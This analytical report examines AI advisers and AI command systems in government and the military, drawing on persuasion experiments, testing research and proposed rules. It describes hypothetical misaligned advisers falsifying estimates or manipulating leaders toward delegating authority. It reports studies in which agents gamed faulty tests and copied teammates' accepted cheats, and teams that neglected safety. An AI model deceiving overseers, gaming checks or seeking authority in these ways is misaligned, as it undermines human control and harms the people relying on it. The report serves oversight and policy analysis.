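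In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

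Covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion in an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The experiment split 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

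Velez and colleagues conclude that other experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world. But this is less reassuring about leaders, who routinely have openly persuasive conversations when they ask their advisers to argue for a course of action.

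The effects of AI persuasion also fade, but this offers less protection in a war than in an election. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A president can order an attack the same afternoon, before the effect fades. A leader who delegated authority to the AI that day might have forgotten its arguments by the following year, but the AI would still have the authority.

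In other respects, leaders should be harder to persuade. The participants in Hackenburg's policy experiments typically talked to a stranger for 14 minutes about an issue where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A president often has firm views, expert staff and a great deal to lose. AI still had an advantage over human persuaders among people who knew more about the issue, but it was smaller, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. None of these experiments tested heads of government or generals.

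These studies also measured opinions and donations, but an adviser could influence a leader by falsifying an estimate. A prime minister who firmly opposed a war with heavy casualties might still approve an attack after reading that it would kill 200 people, when the adviser's real estimate was 2,000. The small effect of covert argument on political opinions is weak evidence of how people respond to a false number they can't check.

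Warning people about AI persuasion may help protect them, but the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which telling participants that someone could instruct an AI to persuade them reduced the AI's influence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. Leaders already know that human advisers have agendas, but they still need advice.

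### Who could contradict the adviser?

Rival advisers could undo much of the damage if they knew what the leader had heard. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans, which found that AI could strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. Later corrections reversed the harm, but the researchers knew which belief to correct. A foreign minister who didn't know that the prime minister had consulted an AI might spend a meeting answering the wrong argument.

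Cabinets help most when their members have different sources of information. If every minister used the same AI model to prepare, they could all arrive with the same mistaken estimate and take their agreement as confirmation. Someone at the meeting would need figures from another source, just as a commander whose battlefield display is run by an AI needs evidence which that AI can't edit.

Legislatures are too slow to stop a strike that a president can order within hours. Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok and not Congress about Venezuela, but only months after the operation. Legislatures have more influence over lasting grants of authority, which often need new laws or money. This influence is useful protection if a misaligned adviser's main goal is delegated authority, but it fails where a leader can delegate existing powers by decree.

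In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful a decision-maker is, the more they need a network of people who hold them to account. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well. She recommends saying where information came from so that others can check it, but warns that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the source it cites. Staff could still check whether the source supports the claim.

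A leader's own aims only partly protect against bad advice from an AI. A prime minister determined to avoid a wider war will probably reject advice to start one. But Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them as objective analysis. A misaligned adviser could exploit this without changing the leader's goals, by encouraging the wishes that suited it and raising doubts about the rest.

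Asking models from several companies would often reveal disagreements. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every response was against it. A second model would therefore be a more informative check on some decisions than on others. Since a single model often gives different answers to the same escalation question, a disagreement between two models is not in itself a sign that either is misaligned.

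Leaders would still need people to work out which model was right. If a conversation contained 37 factual claims, as those in Hackenburg's study did on average, and each took five minutes to check, one aide would need about three hours. That is usually fast enough for a government debating whether to start a war, but too slow for a president deciding how to respond to a reported missile launch.

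## Whether autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command

A leader might hand planning to an AI because an adviser recommended it, but using autonomous weapons could also push an army to do so. If an army had enough drones that chose their own targets, perhaps only software could direct them, and the same software might end up planning the campaign. Limits on autonomous weapons would then also help keep AI out of command. If autonomy in weapons and autonomy in command are unrelated, even a complete ban on such weapons wouldn't stop governments from letting an AI run a headquarters.

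### A chain of five steps

The argument that autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command needs all five of these steps.

| Step | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons multiply | Armies buy more drones, but pilots still choose the targets |
| One person can no longer direct them | Armies divide the drones among enough crews and officers |
| Software coordinates them | Drones that don't coordinate do almost as well |
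| The tempo of war rises | Attacks get faster, but commanders don't have to decide any sooner |
| AI takes over the planning | Armies adopt planning AI no matter how many autonomous weapons they have |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* comes close to arguing that autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command. It reports that Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and says they would be "ungovernable" without shared software. It predicts that such software will eventually make decisions across the whole kill chain.

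Drones have multiplied, and they carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most of the growth has been in drones that a pilot directs. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

These drones need a lot of people because they have too little autonomy. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target. Armies have long directed more weapons than one person can handle by putting officers in charge of other officers. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and each person can direct five drones or five other people. The army needs about 2,500 people in six layers. If better software lets each person at the bottom direct 20 drones, the army needs 625 people in five layers. Large numbers of drones make software attractive because fewer people are needed,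 but people could still command the force.

In Ukraine, software coordinates drones mostly by showing crews what other crews are doing. How much more coordination an army gives to software may depend on the price of a drone. If ten drones each picked one of ten trucks at random and always destroyed it, they would destroy only 6.5 trucks on average, because some would pick the same truck. Destroying nine would take about 22 drones, compared with nine if they coordinated perfectly. At $500 each, the extra 13 drones would cost $6,500, which an army with plenty of drones might be willing to pay.

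The evidence on tempo partly points the other way. Delta, software used in Ukrainian command posts, sharply cut the time that guns took to fire on a reported target, though the guns were not autonomous. Faster attacks also don't always require faster planning. A drone can hit a truck minutes after somebody spots it, but a brigade may still need days of fuel deliveries before it can cross a river.

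The step to planning has the least support. In March 2025, before it had shown an armed drone swarm on American soil, the Pentagon announced its contract for Thunderforge, which is meant to draft theatre-wide plans. Such tools seem to appeal mainly because they save staff time, which even an army without drones would want. Researchers could test whether units with more autonomous weapons adopt planning AI sooner, but nobody seems to have done so.

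Even if each of the last four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four following would be only 41%. That is a reason to doubt the chain, but AI could still enter planning by another route.

### Two technologies with different purposes

According to a rival account, the two kinds of autonomy develop separately. Terminal guidance runs a small vision model on a cheap chip inside the drone, while command tools use data platforms and language models in data centres. Improving a drone's ability to track a truck therefore doesn't improve the tools that help write plans.

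The motives differ too. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the strongest case for autonomous weapons is that they keep working when an enemy cuts their radio links. The case it gives for AI in headquarters is that staff receive more data than people can sort through, and that commanders who learn of events sooner can act sooner. An army could have trouble with its radio links without having too much data, or the reverse.

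Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also warn against treating a whole system as autonomous because one of its functions is. By the same reasoning, an army can let missiles steer themselves and still make every decision about where to send its brigades.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a list of military AI from public data for 2019–2024, which gives this account some support. Three of the five American command systems on the list were in use, compared with one of the seven American weapons and vehicles. Russia had four weapons and vehicles in use and no command system on the list. However, the list contains only examples, and it omits Russian battle-management software that CSIS describes.

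The two technologies are partly linked. Project Maven began because analysts had more drone video than they could watch. The drones' cameras created a demand for AI in headquarters, whether or not the drones carried weapons or chose targets. There is better evidence for this route from drones to command than for the five-step chain, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not close it.

The two technologies may also soon be combined. CSIS argues that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and is poorly suited to planning missions and directing thousands of drones in real time. The Pentagon is testing orchestrator programs for mixed drone fleets, which would fill that gap. If an AI that writes plans could send them straight to an orchestrator, the army would have joined command-level and weapon-level autonomy, whatever its original reasons for adopting each.

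### Which came first

The table compares the two kinds of development in the United States and Ukraine since 2017.

| Date | Country | Command and targeting software | Weapons and drone groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | United States | Project Maven begins, to search drone video | |
| 2019 | United States | The Pentagon sets out goals for CJADC2 | |
| By early 2022 | Ukraine | Volunteers' tools pass targets to artillery | |
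| 2023 | Ukraine | The defence ministry takes over Delta | |
| 2024 | United States | A contract extends Maven to five major commands | |
| About 2024 | Ukraine | | Ten quadcopters attack whatever they find in a trial near Bakhmut |
| 2025 | Ukraine | The minister orders all levels of the armed forces to use Delta | Lock-on guidance spreads across short-range FPV drones |
| 2025 | United States | Thunderforge contract | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group starts work |
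| 2026 | United States | Maven becomes a permanent programme and Agent Network launches | The Pentagon tests an armed swarm in Florida and announces an Autonomous Warfare Command |

In both countries, the software for finding and sharing targets came before the recent wave of AI-guided drones. The gap in Ukraine is longer than the table shows, because volunteers started Delta's map in 2016. Autonomous weapons therefore weren't necessary to get this software started.

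The starting date matters, though, because the Phalanx gun and the Harpy are much older than anything in the table. But those weapons don't give much support either to the claim that autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command, since militaries used them for decades without handing their planning to AI. Perhaps there were too few of them to strain anyone's ability to direct them.

A more serious limitation of the timeline is that the early software collected and displayed information but did not choose objectives or allocate forces. The timeline therefore doesn't rule out that large numbers of autonomous weapons will later lead armies to let software make those decisions.

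Russia's case suggests that imitation is another cause. According to CSIS, Russian military theorists identified Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow has urgently begun building an equivalent called Svod. For China, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list a command tool called ChatBIT and a drone carrier called Jetank, both demonstrated but not in use by 2024. This is too little evidence to establish whether autonomy in weapons or in command came first in China.

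### Weapons that need fewer orders

Better weapon autonomy might even reduce the need for central direction. CSIS anticipates drones that receive a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack themselves. A headquarters would need to give such a drone fewer instructions, just as Moltke needed to give fewer to a capable subordinate. Jamming makes this more likely, because an AI at headquarters can't redirect a drone it can't reach.

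Recent experience in Russia and Ukraine gives it some support. Delta grew out of what front-line soldiers wanted, as did Glaz/Groza, the software that Russian drone units use. CSIS reports that Russia has effectively shelved its own version of CJADC2, which it had pursued for 20 years, in favour of tools like these. But these tools still put many units on a shared network, so they are stronger evidence against grand designs imposed from the top than against central software.

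Central direction might also shift to before launch instead of disappearing. Somebody has to choose the area a drone searches and the kind of target it attacks, and one setting could apply to thousands of drones. Better autonomy would then mean fewer orders, each with larger consequences. A misaligned AI in headquarters would have more difficulty misusing these drones in flight, but it could do more through their settings before launch.

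### Rules that follow the weapon

If command AI can develop without autonomous weapons, rules about those weapons won't be enough to limit it. Yet the most detailed rules apply to weapons. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A planning tool whose plans need a general's signature doesn't meet that definition.

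The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a yearly review after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the update would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations as well as from the weapons themselves.

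CSIS has proposed widening the directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including the software that commands a munition. This would cover a fire-allocation tool that fired the guns by itself. CSIS says its definition would reach any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but the definition seems narrower than that, because an AI that recommends plans or divides shells among brigades doesn't engage targets.

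Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further, proposing extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, even if a person supervises it. That should include most planning tools, though probably not an AI that allocates fuel.

Annett and Giordano would give AI more freedom to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, and would require immediate human approval when it designates or engages targets. This makes sense if the main danger is a mistaken strike. But it would put looser limits on an AI that maintains the commander's picture of the battle, and that role could give a misaligned AI more influence over operations than any single strike would.

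NSPM-11 applies to command software because it requires all AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also orders a separate policy on governing AI in national-security systems, and defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which seems to leave no place for an AI commander. However, its requirements for AI concern a system's qualities more than the decisions it may make. An AI could also write the plans that officers sign without having a place in the chain of command.

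Proposals in Congress have also focused mostly on weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems it covers, and would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would win final passage.

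One provision of the Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whatever system the AI ran on. This rule covers a type of decision instead of a type of weapon, and lawmakers could write similar rules for other decisions, such as moving troops into the capital.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a drone is diving at a bus. The proposal sets no minimum for approving a plan or a target list, though a person needs far longer for those decisions and their consequences may be much larger.

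International negotiations have also concentrated on weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks on developing new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, so the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding.

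GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the convention's expert group, defines an autonomous weapon as any working combination of weapons and "technological components" that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. Command software could count as one of those components if it were connected directly to weapons. A supply system or software that only advised a general probably would not.

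Statements by the American and Chinese governments that month were much broader. Voice of America reported that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China said, in an account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, Bessent's version covers plans, troop movements and supplies as well as strikes. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement he described, and a general could meet its requirement by signing an AI's plan without reading it.

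## Testing and limiting the authority of command systems

A general who signs an AI's plan without reading it relies on whoever tested the AI. Relying on testers can be reasonable for a weapon, because they know what task it has to perform. To test a lock-on drone, they might choose five kinds of vehicle, four kinds of weather, three distances and two levels of jamming, and fly each of the 120 combinations ten times. If all 1,200 flights succeeded, the testers could be 95% confident that the drone fails less than once in 400 flights in such conditions.

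The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, also gives weapons testers limits to check. It requires an autonomous weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its operators intend, and otherwise to stop or ask them for further input. It requires more testing after changes to the system as well, but none of these requirements applies to planning software.

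A planning agent has no comparable boundary. An agent that assigns 12 brigades to six tasks has about 2.2 billion options for a single day. Testers could rely on a sample if similar-looking assignments had similar effects, but Richard and colleagues give an example in which they don't. A force-allocation agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers using a standard method would class both as moving one unit, and might test only the harmless move.

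### Eight assumptions behind military testing

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind established tests by extracting 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewing a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions and argue that AI agents weaken all of them, largely because agents keep memories, choose their own sources and delegate work to other agents. The table applies the assumptions to a lock-on drone and a force-allocation agent.

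| Assumption | Lock-on drone | Force-allocation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | It hits the marked vehicle or misses | Similar moves can have very different effects |
| Testers know the inputs | Video from one camera | The agent chooses which reports to request |
| Connections stay fixed | Camera, motors and radio | New units and data feeds join after approval |
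| Repeated trials are comparable | Flights are short and similar | Each step affects the next, so runs diverge |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | A new software version signals a change | Memory changes the agent without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | Hit the marked vehicle | Priorities shift with the situation |
| Parts behave the same once combined | Tracking and flight software exchange set signals | Other agents send it ordinary prose |
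| A person can supervise | A pilot picks each target | Proposals may arrive faster than officers can read them |

Weapons don't fully meet these assumptions either, since a new type of jammer can make last month's results useless. But testers can usually tell which condition has changed. When they test an agent, they can follow every procedure and still have little reason to expect it to behave the same way in a war.

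Richard and colleagues ran no tests and relied on public descriptions of testing methods, so classified programmes may already have better methods. They call human supervision the largest gap but do not assess how to close it. Their review is therefore good evidence that published methods have gaps, but it gives little indication of how often agents would fail.

### Narrower claims that testers could support

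Richard and colleagues think no published evidence can support a broad claim that a command agent is safe. They think testers could support four narrower claims if the methods mature.

Testers can try to establish whether an agent is reliable within a bounded mission. They might approve a force-allocation agent only to propose moves for 12 named brigades over the next three days, using five named data feeds. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. War is harder to bound because an enemy will try to create situations the testers left out.

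Testers could also check the agent's steps, not just its result. If it recommends keeping a brigade in the capital because it read last week's report, the answer may be right by luck. Checking the steps matters more as tasks get longer. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, all 20 will be right only 67% of the time. Reading so many steps is a lot of work for people, and AI judges are an imperfect substitute. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

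Another claim is that the agent can't break certain rules, because a separate program checks every order before it goes out. The program could block any order that would leave fewer than four battalions in the capital, but a rule like "don't weaken the capital" is too vague for it to check.

Finally, testers could measure how much the agent's decisions vary. If they gave it the same situation 100 times and it sent the brigade away 10 times, the true rate would probably lie between about 6% and 17%. If it sent the brigade away 30 times in a later set of 100, something would have changed, and they could look for the cause.

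The enforced rule seems the most useful of these against a misaligned AI. The other claims rest on tests that a scheming AI could pass. The rule works whatever the agent's aims, as long as the agent can't alter the count of battalions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that passes its tests when working alone may behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

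The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing no teammates' work on the last one | 32% |

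Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped much more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on the same model, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also didn't always last, since every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

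Planning agents might spread a shortcut in the same way. Suppose a supply agent made a river crossing look feasible by counting the same trucks twice, and the planning software accepted the result. Other agents that read the accepted plan might then count trucks twice too.

### Problems that no agent owns

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both.

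The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about five for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

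Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts, ran the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. Another AI read the transcripts and judged whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. Statistically, this accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, though that is a correlation, and the link was weaker for the recommender.

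Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change anyone's work. In a headquarters, an agent with that role might notice that separate plans for fuel, routes and air cover together left the capital undefended. But it would also have more power over the team's work than any other agent, so a hidden aim would be most dangerous in that agent.

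Neither study involved hidden aims. They show that ordinary models can misbehave in teams after behaving well alone, and that a team's good result on one task doesn't predict its result on another. Testing agents one at a time is not enough. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during tests. Richard and colleagues suggest reopening the approval of a whole system whenever its membership or structure changes. Ten agents can form 1,013 teams of two or more, so a military would have to fix the membership in advance and test that team.

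### Separating advice from orders

A military can limit an agent's powers even if it can't predict the agent's behavior. The simplest limit is to let the agent recommend moves but not order them. The agent then can't move forces directly, but it still influences commanders by choosing what they see and which plans they compare.

How much these checks slow command depends on the number of orders. If an agent proposed 120 moves a day and an officer needed ten minutes to check each, that would take 20 hours, or the full shifts of two or three officers. A headquarters could let small moves through automatically, but a misaligned agent might then strip the capital of troops one company at a time. The program that checks orders would have to add up the troops moved over several days and require a signature once the total passed a limit. People would also need real authority over what they sign,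 which auditors could check in the ways described earlier.

### Authority that expires

Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Militaries could treat authority the same way. An agent's permission to allocate forces might end after three days, or as soon as it gained a new data feed, unless an officer renewed it. This reduces the leverage an agent gains by acting for long periods between human decisions. It would also help against a misaligned adviser that persuaded a leader to delegate authority, because the adviser would have to make a persuasive case again at each renewal.

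Renewing an agent's permission takes minutes, but retesting the agent to support that renewal could take much longer. If something important changed every week and each retest took three days, the agent would be out of use 43% of the time. Richard and colleagues describe a quicker check, in which testers keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the live inputs the fielded agent receives, and look for differences between the two. The fielded agent may differ for good reasons, since it has learned things the copy hasn't, so someone would still have to investigate.

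It could be dangerous for an agent's permission to expire in the middle of a battle. A military could let the agent finish actions already under way but not start new ones. The military would also need to make sure that every copy of the agent, and every agent working for it, had lost the permission, because any that had not yet been notified could still issue an order.

### How independent are several suppliers?

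Buying military AI from several suppliers reduces the power that many copies of one model would have by acting alike. Forethought recommends this, partly because a hidden loyalty or security flaw in a sole supplier's model could affect every system at once.

Copies of one model are a poor check on each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula behind the 1.4 figure, three such models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

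That probably understates the value of different suppliers. If three excellent forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error even if they have no flaw in common. A study of programming avoids most of this problem, because correct code exists for each task. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

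These studies measured the models' mistakes and did not examine their aims. A hidden loyalty planted at one company would not necessarily appear in another company's model, so a second supplier may protect better against sabotage than against shared blind spots. This protection works only if the second supplier's model can block the first one's orders. Most of the delay from using two models comes from their disagreements. If they disagreed on 20 of 100 recommendations a day and an officer took 15 minutes to settle each, that would add five hours of work a day.

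### Caps on the forces that one system or person directs

Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A few battalions can be enough, so the cap would have to be low. It would also have to count forces that the person could immobilise, for example by controlling their fuel.

Caps reduce how much a command system can control. They are also the most direct protection against a general who commands perfectly obedient machines. Separating advice from orders does not protect against a general who is entitled to give the orders.

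Dividing command among several systems would slow coordination. If an army divided 12 brigades equally among four systems, 54 of the 66 pairs would be under different systems, so most exchanges of troops between two brigades would need an agreement between headquarters. Reaching one might take an hour, which matters little when the move takes two days. But in air defence, an hour's delay in shifting interceptors from one city to another could be fatal. Weapons that can only hit incoming missiles could be exempt from the division, since they would be of little use for seizing a parliament.

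A cap also fails if the four systems run the same model and act alike, so it works best when the systems come from different suppliers. It also has to stay in force during an emergency. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defense secretary waive its senior reviews of autonomous weapons for urgent military needs. Anyone planning a coup would probably declare an emergency first, so a similar waiver for caps should require the consent of someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislature.
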